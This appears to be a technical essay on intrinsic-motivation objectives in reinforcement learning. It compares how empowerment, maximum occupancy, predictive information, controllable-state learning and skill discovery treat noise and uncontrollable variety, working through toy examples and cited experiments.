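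The formula above is the standard one, but the printed version appears to swap the turns and the readings. In the one-dimensional example with power 15 and noise variance 15, the printed version would give 7.5, which is the uncertainty about the push once we know the result. In one dimension, the printed formulas would still give noisier places lower values, so such an error probably did not create the main result, even if it reached the simulation code. The exact values on the maps still deserve some caution.

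Empowerment was the same at every starting point where the discs could not meet. It dropped to the south-west of the second disc, where the first disc was heading towards it and some sequences led to a collision while others avoided it. The drop was substantial when the second disc was unpredictable, much smaller when it moved in a straight line, and slight when it was immovable. A predictable obstacle may block some destinations, but each sequence still has a predictable result.

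Some starting points where the discs already overlapped had *higher* empowerment than open ground, because the simulated collision pushed the discs apart like a compressed spring and the first disc could partly steer the extra speed. The gain was smaller with an unpredictable neighbour.

Salge and colleagues also let the first disc move greedily towards higher empowerment. From most starting points it collided with the predictable disc, because a predictable collision did not reduce its empowerment. With the unpredictable disc, only three of the paths ended in a collision. Nobody had programmed the disc to avoid collisions, and its behaviour with the predictable disc shows that it was avoiding a source of noise rather than collisions in general.

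This is direct evidence that an empowerment-maximising agent can steer away from noise that depends on where it goes, which the occupancy-maximising agents with a positive β often sought out. The evidence comes from only one arrangement of two discs, and Salge and colleagues compared the paths visually, without a statistical test. They also didn't run an entropy-maximising disc in the same world, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have approached the unpredictable disc. It would have had some reason to, since random collisions would spread out its final positions.

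The method also doesn't distinguish noise from nonlinearity. It assumes that the readings depend linearly on the turns, and anything that doesn't fit ends up in the remainder. Repeated runs with the predictable and immovable discs were identical, so the remainder there came entirely from nonlinearity. Some of the smaller drop near those discs may therefore reflect the sharp change in direction at a collision rather than a loss of control.

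### Adding an action to the causal entropic force

The same subtraction can repair the causal entropic force, which pushes a system towards higher path entropy and has no term for actions. Tiomkin and colleagues define a generalised empowerment, the capacity of the channel from a series of actions to any later stretch of states. Ordinary n-step empowerment uses all the actions and only the final state. If we instead keep only the first action and count the whole path that follows, we get what they call a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing:

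max over p(a₀) of I(A₀; path) = max over p(a₀) of [H(path) − H(path|A₀)]

The first term in the brackets is the path entropy, and the second is the path entropy that remains when we know the agent's initial kick. Subtracting the second term removes all the variation that arises later without the agent's involvement.

In the earlier example, a traveller at a fork could go left to one village or right to three. The maximum path entropy was 2 bits whether the traveller picked among the three villages or a bus driver picked by rolling a die. The kicked version gives 1 bit in both cases, for the choice between left and right, because it discards later choices along with later noise. Two-step empowerment distinguishes the cases, since it is 2 bits when the traveller picks and 1 bit when the driver does.

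Kappen's objection can also apply to the kicked version. Suppose the noise and the strength of the agent's push are the same everywhere, and we can observe the whole path exactly. The first state after the push then contains all the path's information about the push, because later states depend on the push only through that state. In both the doubling and halving systems, a path of any length carries 1.16 bits about the push. The kicked information is the same from every starting point, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one over another.

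Tiomkin and colleagues consider it essential to include sensor noise when comparing states. Random kicks to the system grow at the same rate as the agent's push, but sensor noise doesn't grow. Suppose the only noise is a sensor error of variance 1 at each step. Three steps of sensor readings then carry 3.20 bits of information about a push of variance 4 in the doubling system, and 1.32 bits in the halving system. Sensor noise therefore gives the agent a reason to prefer the unstable doubling system, where the effects of its actions soon become large compared with the sensor error.

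In their pendulum simulation, Tiomkin and colleagues used a half-second horizon and a motor too weak to lift the pendulum directly. The kicked version and ordinary empowerment both swung the pendulum back and forth until it reached the top, then kept it there. The kicked version took about 10 seconds to reach the top, and ordinary empowerment took about 13.

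## Checking what channel capacity still gets wrong

Exact channel capacity is zero for pure noise. If any two actions lead to different outcome probabilities, an agent that sometimes takes each has some control over the outcome, so its empowerment is above zero.

But the control that an agent finds may not be worth having, and the calculation may miss some of the control that it has.

### Control over something useless

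*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* tests empowerment on a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. On its first move, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. *Inspection* immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but turns off the machine's display. *Play* keeps the display on but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. After that, display steps alternate with alarm steps. At each alarm step, the agent observes whether the alarm is ringing, whichever mode it chose. At each display step in play mode, the display shows a digit in one of two colours. The agent's button sets the digit to 0 or 1, and a fair coin toss sets the colour.

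If the agent shows each digit half the time, the display has four equally likely readings, or 2 bits of entropy. Once we know the button, 1 bit remains because of the colour, so empowerment is 1 bit. Empowerment is zero at an alarm step, because the buttons don't affect the alarm, and at every step after an inspection, because the display is off.

An agent that inspects with probability s therefore earns an average of (1 − s)/2 bits per step over a long run. This average is highest when s is zero, so an agent that maximises it never inspects. The same is true for discounted totals at any discount factor below 1, and for n-step empowerment with any fixed n.

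To see what the agent gives up, suppose someone must guess from the agent's record alone what an inspection would have revealed. For any stopping time, we can compare a world where the alarm never rings with one where it rings only after that time. If the agent skipped the inspection, its record shows the same silence in both worlds, so the guesser must say "it will ring" with the same probability q in both. That answer is wrong with probability q in the first world and 1 − q in the second, and at least one of these is ½ or more. If the agent inspects with probability s, the guesser can be wrong only in runs without an inspection, so the lowest achievable worst-case error is (1 − s)/2, which the guesser achieves by tossing a fair coin in those runs.

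An agent loses no information by inspecting instead of playing. The display follows the same known rule whether or not the alarm will ring, so someone with an inspecting agent's record could simulate any session of play by tossing coins for the colours and copying the alarm readings.

An error of one half is the worst case, so the loss from skipping the inspection is often smaller than that figure suggests. Suppose the agent starts by giving even odds that the alarm will ever ring, and considers each successive delay half as likely as the one before. After ten silent alarm steps, it would put the chance of a later alarm at 1 in 1,025, so a patient agent in play mode would become nearly sure of the answer, though never certain.

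Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a measure of control, not of learning. Salge and colleagues say that it identifies preferable states in an environment the agent already knows, and does not focus on learning or exploration. It measures control correctly in the alarm machine example, because an agent that inspects loses a display that responded to its buttons, and imitating the display with coins would not bring it back. The example is a problem only if you expect an empowerment-maximising agent to find things out, as an agent rewarded for information gain would.

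A more serious complaint is that capacity ignores what the control is good for. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, consider a robot that tries to empower a person without knowing what the person wants. Suppose the person might want to watch any of four films. One remote has four buttons, each of which starts a different film, so it gives the person 2 bits of empowerment. Another can't start a film, but it can set the television's standby light to any of 1,024 shades, which gives 10 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would hand over the second remote. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the difference in empowerment can be arbitrarily large, even when the larger value comes entirely from control that serves none of the person's possible goals.

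They compare empowerment with *individual power*, a measure by Heitzig and Potham that starts from a list of possible goals. If C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g by trying, individual power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over the goals

The exponent ζ is at least 1, and larger values favour reliable success. The film remote scores 2 bits, and the light remote scores minus infinity because it can't start any of the films. If each button on the film remote worked only half the time, its score with ζ = 2 would be 0 bits, the same as a remote that reliably started just one film.

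A remote can also give a person full influence over what plays without ever playing the film they want. Suppose each of its four buttons starts a different film from the one on its label, and the person trusts the labels. Empowerment is still 2 bits, because the buttons still have four distinct results. An observer who knew the wiring could work out from the film on the screen which one the person had wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this information *goal revelation* and prove that such rewiring leaves it unchanged while reducing every chance of success to zero.

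Their main theorem is more favourable to empowerment, showing that individual power sets a minimum for it. For example, to reach any of four separate goals reliably, a person must be able to bring about at least four distinguishable outcomes, which takes at least 2 bits of empowerment. Low empowerment therefore rules out reliable success at many different goals, although high empowerment doesn't guarantee success at any of them. In simulations of random one-step worlds, the two measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

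To exclude useless control, someone has to supply a list of goals, and empowerment was attractive because it didn't need one. It was meant to explain why control is worth having before there is a specific use for it, such as owning a corkscrew before having a bottle to open. That reasoning works if control that is useful for one thing tends to be useful for others, as with money or sugar, but not if most of the available control is over things of little use, such as standby lights.

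### Control that depends on watching

Standard n-step empowerment is *open-loop*, meaning the agent commits to its whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose a fair coin lands in plain view, showing tails (0) or heads (1), and the agent then presses button 0 or button 1. A lamp lights up if the two numbers differ and stays dark if they match, which is the logical operation XOR (exclusive or).

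If the agent had to choose its button before the coin landed, either button would light the lamp half the time, so the capacity would be zero, as in the noise room. But an agent that watches the coin can control the lamp perfectly by pressing the matching button to keep it dark and the other button to light it.

Once the coin has landed, one-step empowerment is correctly 1 bit. The measurement leaves out the agent's control only when we start measuring before the toss. This problem doesn't arise in a deterministic world, where an agent that knows the rules can predict everything it will see.

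In the 2013 experiment by Salge and colleagues, the disc chose a new turn after every move, but its empowerment was calculated as the channel capacity of four turns fixed in advance. The calculation therefore ignored the disc's ability to dodge the unpredictable disc after seeing it swerve. Some of the drop in empowerment near the unpredictable disc may reflect this assumption rather than a real loss of control.

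We can't correct the measure just by letting the actions depend on what the agent sees and then calculating ordinary mutual information, which can be positive even when the actions have no effect. Suppose the lamp is broken, and the agent always presses the button that matches the coin. The press changes nothing, but it reveals how the coin landed, so the actions and the record of events share 1 bit.

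*Directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, avoids this mistake by taking account of the order of events:

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, A_t; S_t | S₀, …, S_{t−1}), summed over t = 1 to n

For each new state S_t, the formula measures how much information the actions *up to that point* provide about it beyond what the earlier states provide. In the broken-lamp example, the agent presses the button after the coin has landed, so the press doesn't count as information about the coin. The lamp stays dark whatever the agent does, so the total is zero.

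Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define *closed-loop* empowerment as the largest directed information that any policy can achieve when each action may depend on all the agent's past actions and observations. This can never be lower than the open-loop value, because the policies include fixed action sequences, for which directed information equals mutual information, and because the measure uses the whole series of states, including the final one.

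With a working lamp, the coin toss contributes nothing and the lamp contributes 1 bit, as it should. The agent gets this bit even if it doesn't watch the coin, because the measure includes the coin in the record, and someone who sees both the coin and the lamp can work out which button the agent pressed.

Watching the coin changes the total when some results lead to more options than others. Suppose matching the coin lets the agent into the control room, where it presses one of four working buttons, and failing to match it leads to a dead end. An agent that guesses gets 1 bit for its choice at the coin. The buttons offer 2 more bits, but the agent reaches them only half the time, so they add 1 bit on average, for a total of 2 bits. An agent that watches can control how often it enters, and does best by entering four times in five. The dead end and the four control room results are then equally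 likely, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

The closed-loop measure also answers an objection from Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, who criticised empowerment for not being a sum of rewards at each step. If the agent sees the full state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, then each term of the directed information depends only on the latest action. We can therefore calculate the total backwards from the last step:

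E_n(s) = max over p(a) of [I(A;S'|s) + Σ p(s'|s) E_{n−1}(s')], with E₀ = 0

Here p(s'|s) is the chance of reaching s' when the agent picks its actions according to p(a).

Counting whole paths treats two routes to the same place as different results. For two moves by the robot on the tiled floor, the closed-loop measure therefore gives 4.64 bits instead of 3.70, even if only the destination matters. The measure also doesn't change the result for the alarm machine, where the agent's buttons still affect the display but not the alarm.

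### Noise that the agent could learn to predict

An agent has to calculate its empowerment from its own model of the world, so anything the model can't predict counts as noise. Suppose a panel has two buttons and two lamps. The wiring is fixed, either straight or crossed, and the agent considers both equally likely. In its model, each button lights either lamp with probability ½, so its empowerment at the panel is zero. A single press would reveal the wiring, and from then on the agent would have 1 bit of control.

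A familiar panel nearby has buttons that give the wrong result one time in ten, so its capacity is 0.531 bits. An agent that compares the two panels by their one-step empowerment will prefer the familiar one. Planning a longer sequence in advance and measuring only the final lamp wouldn't raise the unknown panel's capacity above zero, because the last press would still light either lamp with equal probability.

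The comparison changes if we count every lamp that lights up along the way, as the closed-loop measure does. At the unknown panel, the first press adds nothing and each later press adds 1 bit. Over two presses, the unknown panel gives 1 bit and the familiar one gives 1.06. Over three, the unknown panel gives 2 bits and the familiar one gives 1.59, so an agent that looks three presses ahead has a reason to find out how the unknown panel works. If the wiring changed at random before every press and the agent could not see it, the panel would give zero bits over any number of presses.

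Salge and colleagues anticipated much of this in discussing their two-disc experiment. They point out that what matters is how well the first agent's model predicts another agent's behaviour, not how predetermined that behaviour is. Their example is walking down Oxford Street, a busy shopping street in London, at peak time. Someone who understood how another person would move could walk closer to them with less risk of a collision, and so lose less empowerment. An artificial agent would need a separate model of each person to do the same.

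They also speculate that how well empowerment suits exploration depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Avoiding an unpredictable neighbour preserves empowerment in the short term, but spending time with the neighbour might lead to a better model of it, and so to more empowerment in later meetings. They distinguish noise that an agent can learn to predict from noise that is "actually random". The two-panel calculation supports their suggestion, but only if the measure counts what happens along the way and the agent's model includes the possible wirings. An agent whose model treated the lamps as random would see no reason to investigate.

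Their experiment did not test any of this, because neither moving neighbour left the first disc anything to learn.

An agent with a wrong model can also overestimate its control. If it wrongly believed that the noise room's four buttons worked, it would calculate 2 bits of empowerment there and might go in. Salge and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately use a false model. An agent that believed collisions would break it would avoid them all, including those with predictable neighbours.

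A neighbour that is also pursuing empowerment is harder to model. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats the effects of other agents' actions as noise. Each agent in turn chooses the distribution of actions that maximises its own empowerment given that noise, until no agent can gain by changing. In the earlier example of an agent that pushes with a power of 15, a neighbour whose pushes raised the noise variance from 1 to 15 would cut empowerment from 2 bits to 0.5. If the agent knew the neighbour's next push, it could allow for it and recover the full 2 bits.

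In Shah and colleagues' model, an agent scores a state by assuming that these neighbours will act at random in the way that would give them the most information about their effects. When it chooses an action, it assumes that they will do nothing. Neither assumption accurately describes a neighbour steering towards higher empowerment, so some of the noise in these calculations may be behaviour that a better model would predict.

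Estimation errors can also make an agent appear to have control where it has none. If an agent pressed each of the noise room's four buttons once, it would see four different states two times in three, and a calculation based on those presses alone would then give it 2 bits of control. After 100 presses of each button, the average error would fall to about 0.08 bits. But approximate methods add their own errors, and an upper bound on capacity can be above zero when the true capacity is zero.

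### Keeping options open without using them

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that empowerment produces dull behaviour even when the model is accurate. They simulated empowerment-maximising agents in two of the worlds they had used for occupancy-maximising agents. In the four-room grid, the agent calculated the five-step empowerment of every state it could reach in one move, and moved to the one with the highest. It preferred the middle of the room, from which it could reach the most places, and went to the food when its energy ran low. It alternated between these two spots indefinitely, while the occupancy-maximising agent visited all four rooms.

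In the other world, each agent pushed a cart to balance a pole on it. The empowerment-maximising agent looked three pushes, or 0.6 seconds, ahead. It kept the pole close to upright with constant small corrections, much like an agent rewarded only for staying alive. The occupancy-maximising agent swung the pole from side to side through a wide range of angles, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing. They note that the little randomness in the empowerment-maximising agent's behaviour came from errors in estimating empowerment, and that better estimates would make it even more predictable.

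The occupancy principle maximises varied behaviour, so it would be surprising if another objective produced more of it. The comparison also doesn't test how either objective handles noise, because both worlds were deterministic. It does show that empowerment, at least with a greedy rule for choosing actions, doesn't explain why animals keep moving in varied ways when they have nothing to do.

Supporters of empowerment can reply that it measures potential rather than behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues criticise the method for leading agents to unstable positions and keeping them there. In *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017) describe this behaviour as typical of empowerment, which they recommend as a way to control an agent *before* it has a task. On this view, holding the pole upright is like a tennis player returning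 to the middle of the baseline between shots.

Shah and colleagues make a similar claim about groups, suggesting that highly empowered arrangements are especially easy to steer towards outside goals because a small signal can have a large effect. Their evidence comes from two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. When one pendulum acted to increase the other's empowerment, the other could reach the upright position with a weaker motor than it needed when each acted for itself. This shows that one agent can help another into a position of high empowerment, but not that the position is useful for later tasks. They leave for future work the obvious test, a controller that first raises empowerment and then pursues a goal.

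Their simulations also suggest that empowerment doesn't always lead to stillness or uniformity. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, the usual rule of turning to match neighbours made all the agents fly in the same direction, and average empowerment fell as they lost control over their own headings. When each agent also steered to increase its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. The agents flew at constant speed in both cases, so empowerment explains the flock's pattern but not its continued motion.

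If empowerment measures only potential, we need something else to explain when an agent uses its options. Suppose an agent has one match and three candles. It can light any one of them or none, which gives it four possible outcomes and 2 bits of empowerment. Once it has used the match, its empowerment is zero. If nothing else in its world changes, an agent that maximises empowerment will never light a candle.

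## Choosing among other ways to exclude uncontrollable variety

Some objectives other than channel capacity also avoid rewarding noise. Some are easier to calculate, and some reward the agent for using its options. They differ in what else they exclude and in what they still reward.

The four rooms don't separate all these objectives, so we need a fifth. The *clock room* has four buttons that do nothing and a 16-phase clock that advances one phase at every step. The clock is deterministic, but the agent can't control it.

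### Rewarding only the choice of action

The simplest correction is to set β, the weight on random outcomes in the maximum occupancy principle, to zero. With α = 1, the agent then maximises

V(s) = expected value of Σ γᵗ H(A|s_t)

The agent earns nothing for random outcomes, so the noise room loses its advantage. But it is still rewarded for presses that have no effect, so an agent with four buttons earns 2 bits per press in every room, including the clock room. In a room with nine buttons that do nothing, it would earn 3.17 bits per press, more than in the control room.

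Noise can still lower the score indirectly, by taking away the agent's choice of where to go next. Suppose two buttons lead to two places, one with four actions and the other with a single action, and the run ends after one action there. If each button always leads to its own place, the agent can favour the place with four actions, and with no discounting its best score is log₂(4 + 1), or 2.32 bits. If both buttons pick a place by a fair coin toss, the best score is 2 bits: 1 bit for the press plus an average of 1 bit afterwards. The noise lowers the best score by 0.32 bits, although the formula has no term for noise. If the two places were equally good, the noise would not lower it.

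An agent with this objective does light a candle. If it has no choices left once it has used the match, and γ is 0.9, it has about a 23% chance at each step of lighting one of the three candles. Waiting has a higher value than lighting any particular candle, but the agent also gains entropy by varying its actions.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show how varied such behaviour can be in a simulation of a mouse and a cat. The mouse maximises the entropy of its future actions. The cat chases it, moving partly at random, and cannot enter the mouse's home. The mouse gets no reward for the cat's randomness. It often teases the cat into chasing it around an obstacle, which leaves the food unguarded. It runs clockwise and anticlockwise almost equally often, while a mouse rewarded only for staying alive goes clockwise 90% of the time.

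Setting β to zero makes sense if the goal is varied behaviour and the designer can list, for each state, only the actions that have different effects. Without such a list, an agent can earn its reward by switching between actions that have the same effect.

### Penalising random outcomes

A negative β goes further and charges the agent for randomness. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that this would approximate empowerment while keeping a reward that adds up step by step. With α = 1 and β = −1, the score for one press is

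J = H(A) − H(S'|A)

The penalised score is 2 bits in the control room, −2 in the noise room, 0 in the mixed room and 2 in the dead-button room. The capacities, in the same order, are 2, 0, 2 and 0 bits. The score ranks the noise room last, as intended, but it also ranks the dead-button room above the mixed room, where the agent has full control over which group of states it reaches.

To see when the approximation works, compare it with another way of writing mutual information. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, express empowerment as the largest value of

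I(A;S') = H(A) − H(A|S')

The two formulas differ only in the last term. The penalised score subtracts the uncertainty about the state once we know the button, and mutual information subtracts the uncertainty about the button once we know the state. We can add up the total uncertainty about button and state in either order, so

H(A) + H(S'|A) = H(S') + H(A|S')

Rearranging gives

J = I(A;S') + H(A) − H(S')

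The penalised score therefore equals the mutual information exactly when outcomes and actions have the same entropy. In the mixed room, the outcomes have 4 bits of entropy and the presses have 2, so the score is 2 bits too low. In the dead-button room, the outcomes have 0 bits, so the score is 2 bits too high.

The two buttons that go wrong one time in ten meet the condition. The presses and the outcomes each have 1 bit of entropy, and the score is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, which is the channel's capacity. The same holds whenever there are as many outcomes as actions, every action is equally noisy, and choosing the actions equally often makes all outcomes equally likely. To rank states, H(A) − H(S') only needs to be the same in all of them.

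Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help in the other cases. The mixed room scores 2 + 2β and the dead-button room always scores 2, so every negative β wrongly ranks the dead-button room higher. In the hallway with a door to each of the four rooms, an agent with β = −1 and γ = 0.9 would enter the dead-button room 42% of the time and the mixed room 12%.

A penalty can also make death attractive. A dead agent still scores zero, but an agent that had to live in the noise room could do no better than press the buttons equally often and lose 2 bits at every step, so dying would raise its score. This can't happen when β is zero or above, because no step then has a negative reward.

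*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* accepts that a negative β approximates empowerment but calls it a departure from the spirit of the occupancy principle. That principle was derived by requiring rarer steps to bring larger gains, whereas a negative β penalises rarer outcomes more heavily. The penalised score is still convenient where each action has its own usual result and errors are about equally likely everywhere, as with a robot arm whose motors sometimes slip.

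### Rewarding what the past predicts

White noise has no pattern, so nothing in its past helps to predict its future. *Predictive information* is the mutual information between the past and the future of what the agent senses. Nihat Ay and colleagues proposed it in 2008 as a drive for autonomous robots. The simplest version compares each state with the next:

I(S;S') = H(S') − H(S'|S)

The first term rewards variety, and the second subtracts the variety that can't be predicted from the present state. In the noise room, none of the variety can be predicted, so the score is zero.

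In the clock room, all 16 phases are equally common over a long run, which gives 4 bits of entropy, and the present phase determines the next one exactly. The score is 4 bits at every step. Empowerment is zero, because the agent can't stop the clock or change its phase. An agent choosing a room by predictive information would sit and watch the clock, even after it knew perfectly well how the clock worked. (A reward for learning progress would have run out by then.)

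Predictive information rewards an agent for having a routine, so the control room's score depends on how the agent behaves. If it presses the buttons at random, each state is independent of the one before, and the predictive information is zero even though every button works. If it presses them in a fixed rotation, the states follow a cycle of four, and the score is 2 bits. A rotation also scores 2 bits in the mixed room.

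A version that uses the whole past and future has no such limit. An agent with enough memory could score 4 bits in the control room by repeating a pattern of 16 presses, and it would score more with a longer pattern.

Most real-world noise is correlated over time. A light that is on half the time and keeps its state with probability 0.9 at each step carries 0.531 bits of predictive information, even if the agent has no influence on it. An agent rewarded for predictive information would also get some reward from observing weather, traffic and other people's movements.

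We can get from predictive information to control by subtracting what the agent could have predicted without knowing its action:

I(A;S'|S) = I(S,A;S') − I(S;S')

In the clock room, both terms on the right are 4 bits, so their difference is zero. In the control room with random presses, the first term is 2 bits and the second is zero, so the difference is 2 bits. Empowerment maximises this difference. Predictive information by itself suits a robot whose sensors mostly report on its own body, because few of the regular processes it senses can then continue without its involvement.

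### Counting only what the agent can influence

Another approach keeps the entropy but changes what it measures. If φ(S') is the part of the next state that the agent can influence, the objective is

H(φ(S')) = −Σ p(φ) log₂ p(φ)

The designer of a small simulation can write φ down, but a robot with a camera has to learn it from images, where its own arm and the traffic outside the window both appear only as pixels.

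Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, set out conditions under which an agent can do this. Their example is a walker on a path beside a pond. The walker's position is the *endogenous* state s, which depends on the walker's actions. The ducks, the ripples and the light make up the exogenous state ξ. The two parts start independently and evolve separately:

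T(s', ξ' | s, ξ, a) = T(s'|s,a) × T(ξ'|ξ)

Each image must also contain enough information to work out both parts. Efroni and colleagues call this setting an *exogenous block Markov decision process*.

An *inverse model* looks at two successive images and predicts the action taken between them. If the agent's policy π ignores the ducks, Bayes' rule gives

p(a | s, ξ, s', ξ') = π(a|s) T(s'|s,a) T(ξ'|ξ) / Σ_b π(b|s) T(s'|s,b) T(ξ'|ξ)

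The factor for the ducks appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. A model can therefore predict actions as well as possible without any information about the ducks. The factor doesn't cancel if the policy responds to the exogenous state, as with the person who carried an umbrella whenever it rained. An inverse model would then encode the rain, because it helps to predict whether the person carries the umbrella.

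Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, *Predictive Path Elimination*, applies the same idea to whole sequences of actions, which they call paths:

1. Take the paths kept so far and extend each by every possible action.
2. Follow one of the extended paths, chosen at random, and record the final image. Repeat this many times.
3. Train a classifier to guess from the image which path produced it.
4. If the classifier gives two paths nearly the same probability on every image, conclude that they lead to the same endogenous state, and drop one of them.
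5. Move to the next time step and start again.

In our rooms, each button is a path of length one. The algorithm compares two buttons by the average difference between the probabilities that the classifier gives them. With four buttons, it drops one of a pair if this difference is 0.156 or less. In the control and mixed rooms, the difference is 0.5 for every pair, so the algorithm keeps all four buttons. In the other three rooms, the difference is zero, so it keeps only one. The logarithms of these counts, 2 bits and 0 bits, match the capacities.

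The method works in the mixed room because the room's 16 states form four groups of four positions, and the agent chooses the group but not the position within it. Entropy over the groups alone is 2 bits.

For S endogenous states, A actions and H steps, the number of samples the algorithm needs grows in proportion to (SA)²H, times a logarithm that depends on the classifier. Doubling the number of endogenous states therefore roughly quadruples the samples needed. Adding exogenous variety, such as more ducks on the pond, has no direct effect. But the guarantee holds only if the endogenous part is almost deterministic, with a level of randomness no higher than 1/(4SH). For a world with ten endogenous states and 20 steps, that limit is 1 in 800.

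### Why one step is too short

An inverse model that compares only successive images can leave out too much. Suppose an agent moves one square clockwise or anticlockwise at each step on a circular track of nine squares, numbered 0 to 8. If each square is labelled with the remainder when its number is divided by three, a clockwise step always changes the label from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, or 2 to 0, and an anticlockwise step does the reverse. Three labels are therefore enough to predict every action, and an encoder that uses as few labels as possible will treat squares 0, 3 and 6 as the same place. An agent rewarded for the entropy of these labels could earn the maximum of 1.58 bits without leaving four neighbouring squares.

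*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) introduces AC-State, which looks further ahead. It predicts the *first* action from the current image and the image k steps later, for a range of values of k. From square 6, three clockwise steps lead to square 0 and three anticlockwise steps lead to square 3. To predict the first of those steps, a model must tell squares 0 and 3 apart. Looking up to four steps ahead separates every pair of squares on the track.

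AC-State also limits the number of labels, because a model could otherwise predict actions perfectly and still record every duck. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) lists the conditions for Lamb and colleagues' guarantee. There must be finitely many endogenous states and actions, and the endogenous part must be fully deterministic. The agent's behaviour must cover the state space well. The model must look at least as many steps ahead as the shortest route between the two states that are farthest apart, which is four steps on the nine-square track. Finally, the method must pick the encoder with the fewest labels among those that predict actions best.

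Unlike the path algorithm, AC-State doesn't need to return the agent to a fixed starting point. Lamb and colleagues tested it on a robot arm with changing lights and backgrounds, in a maze with other agents, and in a simulated house. The states it found were nearly identical to the true ones.

In 2024 Alexander Levine, Peter Stone and Amy Zhang described cases where AC-State still learns the wrong states. They added a forward model, which predicts the next label from the current label and the action.

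The right answer isn't always obvious. On a track of six squares, the multi-step model gives opposite squares the same label, however long its horizon. The labels therefore omit only whether the agent is on an odd or an even square. This works as a two-phase clock that the agent can't control, because it has to move at every step and so alternates between odd and even squares whatever it does.

### Noise that an action sets off

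In the exogenous setting, the agent's actions are assumed not to affect the noise. Suppose instead that one button leaves a television blank and another makes it show one of 16 patterns at random. An agent that maximises the entropy of the whole screen presses the second button 16 times in 17 and gets 4.09 bits of entropy, although its capacity is 1 bit.

This television doesn't fit Efroni and colleagues' conditions. If we put the pattern in the endogenous state, that state is far too random. If we assume the patterns continue behind the blank screen, the image no longer reveals the exogenous state. An inverse model may still give the right answer, though without a guarantee. Whether the screen is blank is enough to identify the button the agent pressed, so the model can give all 16 patterns the same label. Entropy over the labels is then at most 1 bit.

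This works less well for the vacuum cleaner with a horn. Suppose the cat stays where it is until the robot sounds the horn, then runs to one of 16 spots at random, possibly the same one. To tell whether the horn sounded, the model has to compare the cat's position before and after, so it needs a separate label for every spot. Keeping the position is reasonable, because the robot influences it. But a robot rewarded for the entropy of that position would sound the horn at every step and collect 4 bits of noise each time. Its capacity is only 0.83 bits, because it can only choose whether to disturb the cat.

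The remedy is to select features with the inverse model, then measure mutual information over them instead of entropy. Entropy over controllable features is safe when the part of the world the agent controls is close to deterministic, and it is most useful when the observations are images that also show a lot of unrelated activity.

### Recent extensions, and what these methods discard

Later work relaxes some of the other assumptions. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) learns the controllable states from recordings that don't include the agent's actions. It still assumes that controllable states change deterministically and that the noise is independent of the actions. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) allows controllable states to change at random, but studies the different problem of inferring the actions behind a video.

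*Sensorimotor World Models* uses a one-step inverse model with continuous states and actions, possibly random dynamics and no limit on the number of labels. It acknowledges that its setting differs from that of the published guarantees in all these respects. Its conditions are closer to a real robot's, but the theory doesn't yet cover them.

Even a perfect set of controllable features may leave out something the agent needs. A pedestrian, for example, can't change a traffic light but must pay attention to it. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) sorts features by whether the agent can change them and whether they affect its reward. Features like the traffic light, which affect reward but are outside the agent's control, are the hardest to handle. Methods based on controllability discard them, and methods based on prediction do too if they change unpredictably,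 because only a reward signal distinguishes them from irrelevant noise.

However, Efroni and colleagues point out that a method that merges states with the same future rewards will merge all states until the agent finds its first reward, so it doesn't help the agent find one.

*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) keeps both the controllable and uncontrollable parts of the state and labels each one. Its learning algorithms use the fact that the agent's actions can't affect the uncontrollable part. This is better than discarding features if the agent will eventually have a task, but someone must supply the labels.

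Lamb and colleagues' definition of the endogenous state includes anything that affects the agent's control, even if the agent can't control it, such as an obstacle in the way of the robot arm. A drawbridge that opened and closed at random would therefore be part of the endogenous state, and its randomness would add to the entropy.

### Rewarding skills that an observer can tell apart

The last correction rewards an agent for having several recognisably different ways of behaving. *Diversity Is All You Need*, or DIAYN, a method published by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues in 2019, draws a label Z at the start of each run. The label stands for a *skill*, and the agent's policy depends on it. The objective is

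I(Z;S) + α H(A|S,Z)

The first term is high when the state reveals which skill the agent is using. In practice, a classifier predicts the skill from the state, and the agent gets more reward when the prediction is correct. The second term rewards varied actions within each skill.

Noise can't raise the first term by itself. In the control room or the mixed room, an agent with four skills can give each one its own button. An observer can then always identify the skill from the resulting state, so the term is 2 bits. In the noise room, the dead-button room and the clock room, every skill leads to the same distribution of states, so the term is zero.

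The second term can undo this correction. If we score a single press with α = 1, the value in DIAYN's theoretical formula, skills that press at random earn 2 bits in the noise room, the same as perfectly distinguishable skills in the control room. With α = 0.1, a value DIAYN's implementation uses, the random skills earn only 0.2 bits in the noise room.

Skills also avoid a weakness of empowerment with fixed action sequences. In the earlier example, where a lamp lit up when a coin and a button differed, fixed action sequences had zero capacity. Skills can respond to the coin, so one skill can light the lamp and another can keep it dark. An observer can then identify the skill from the lamp, which gives the full 1 bit.

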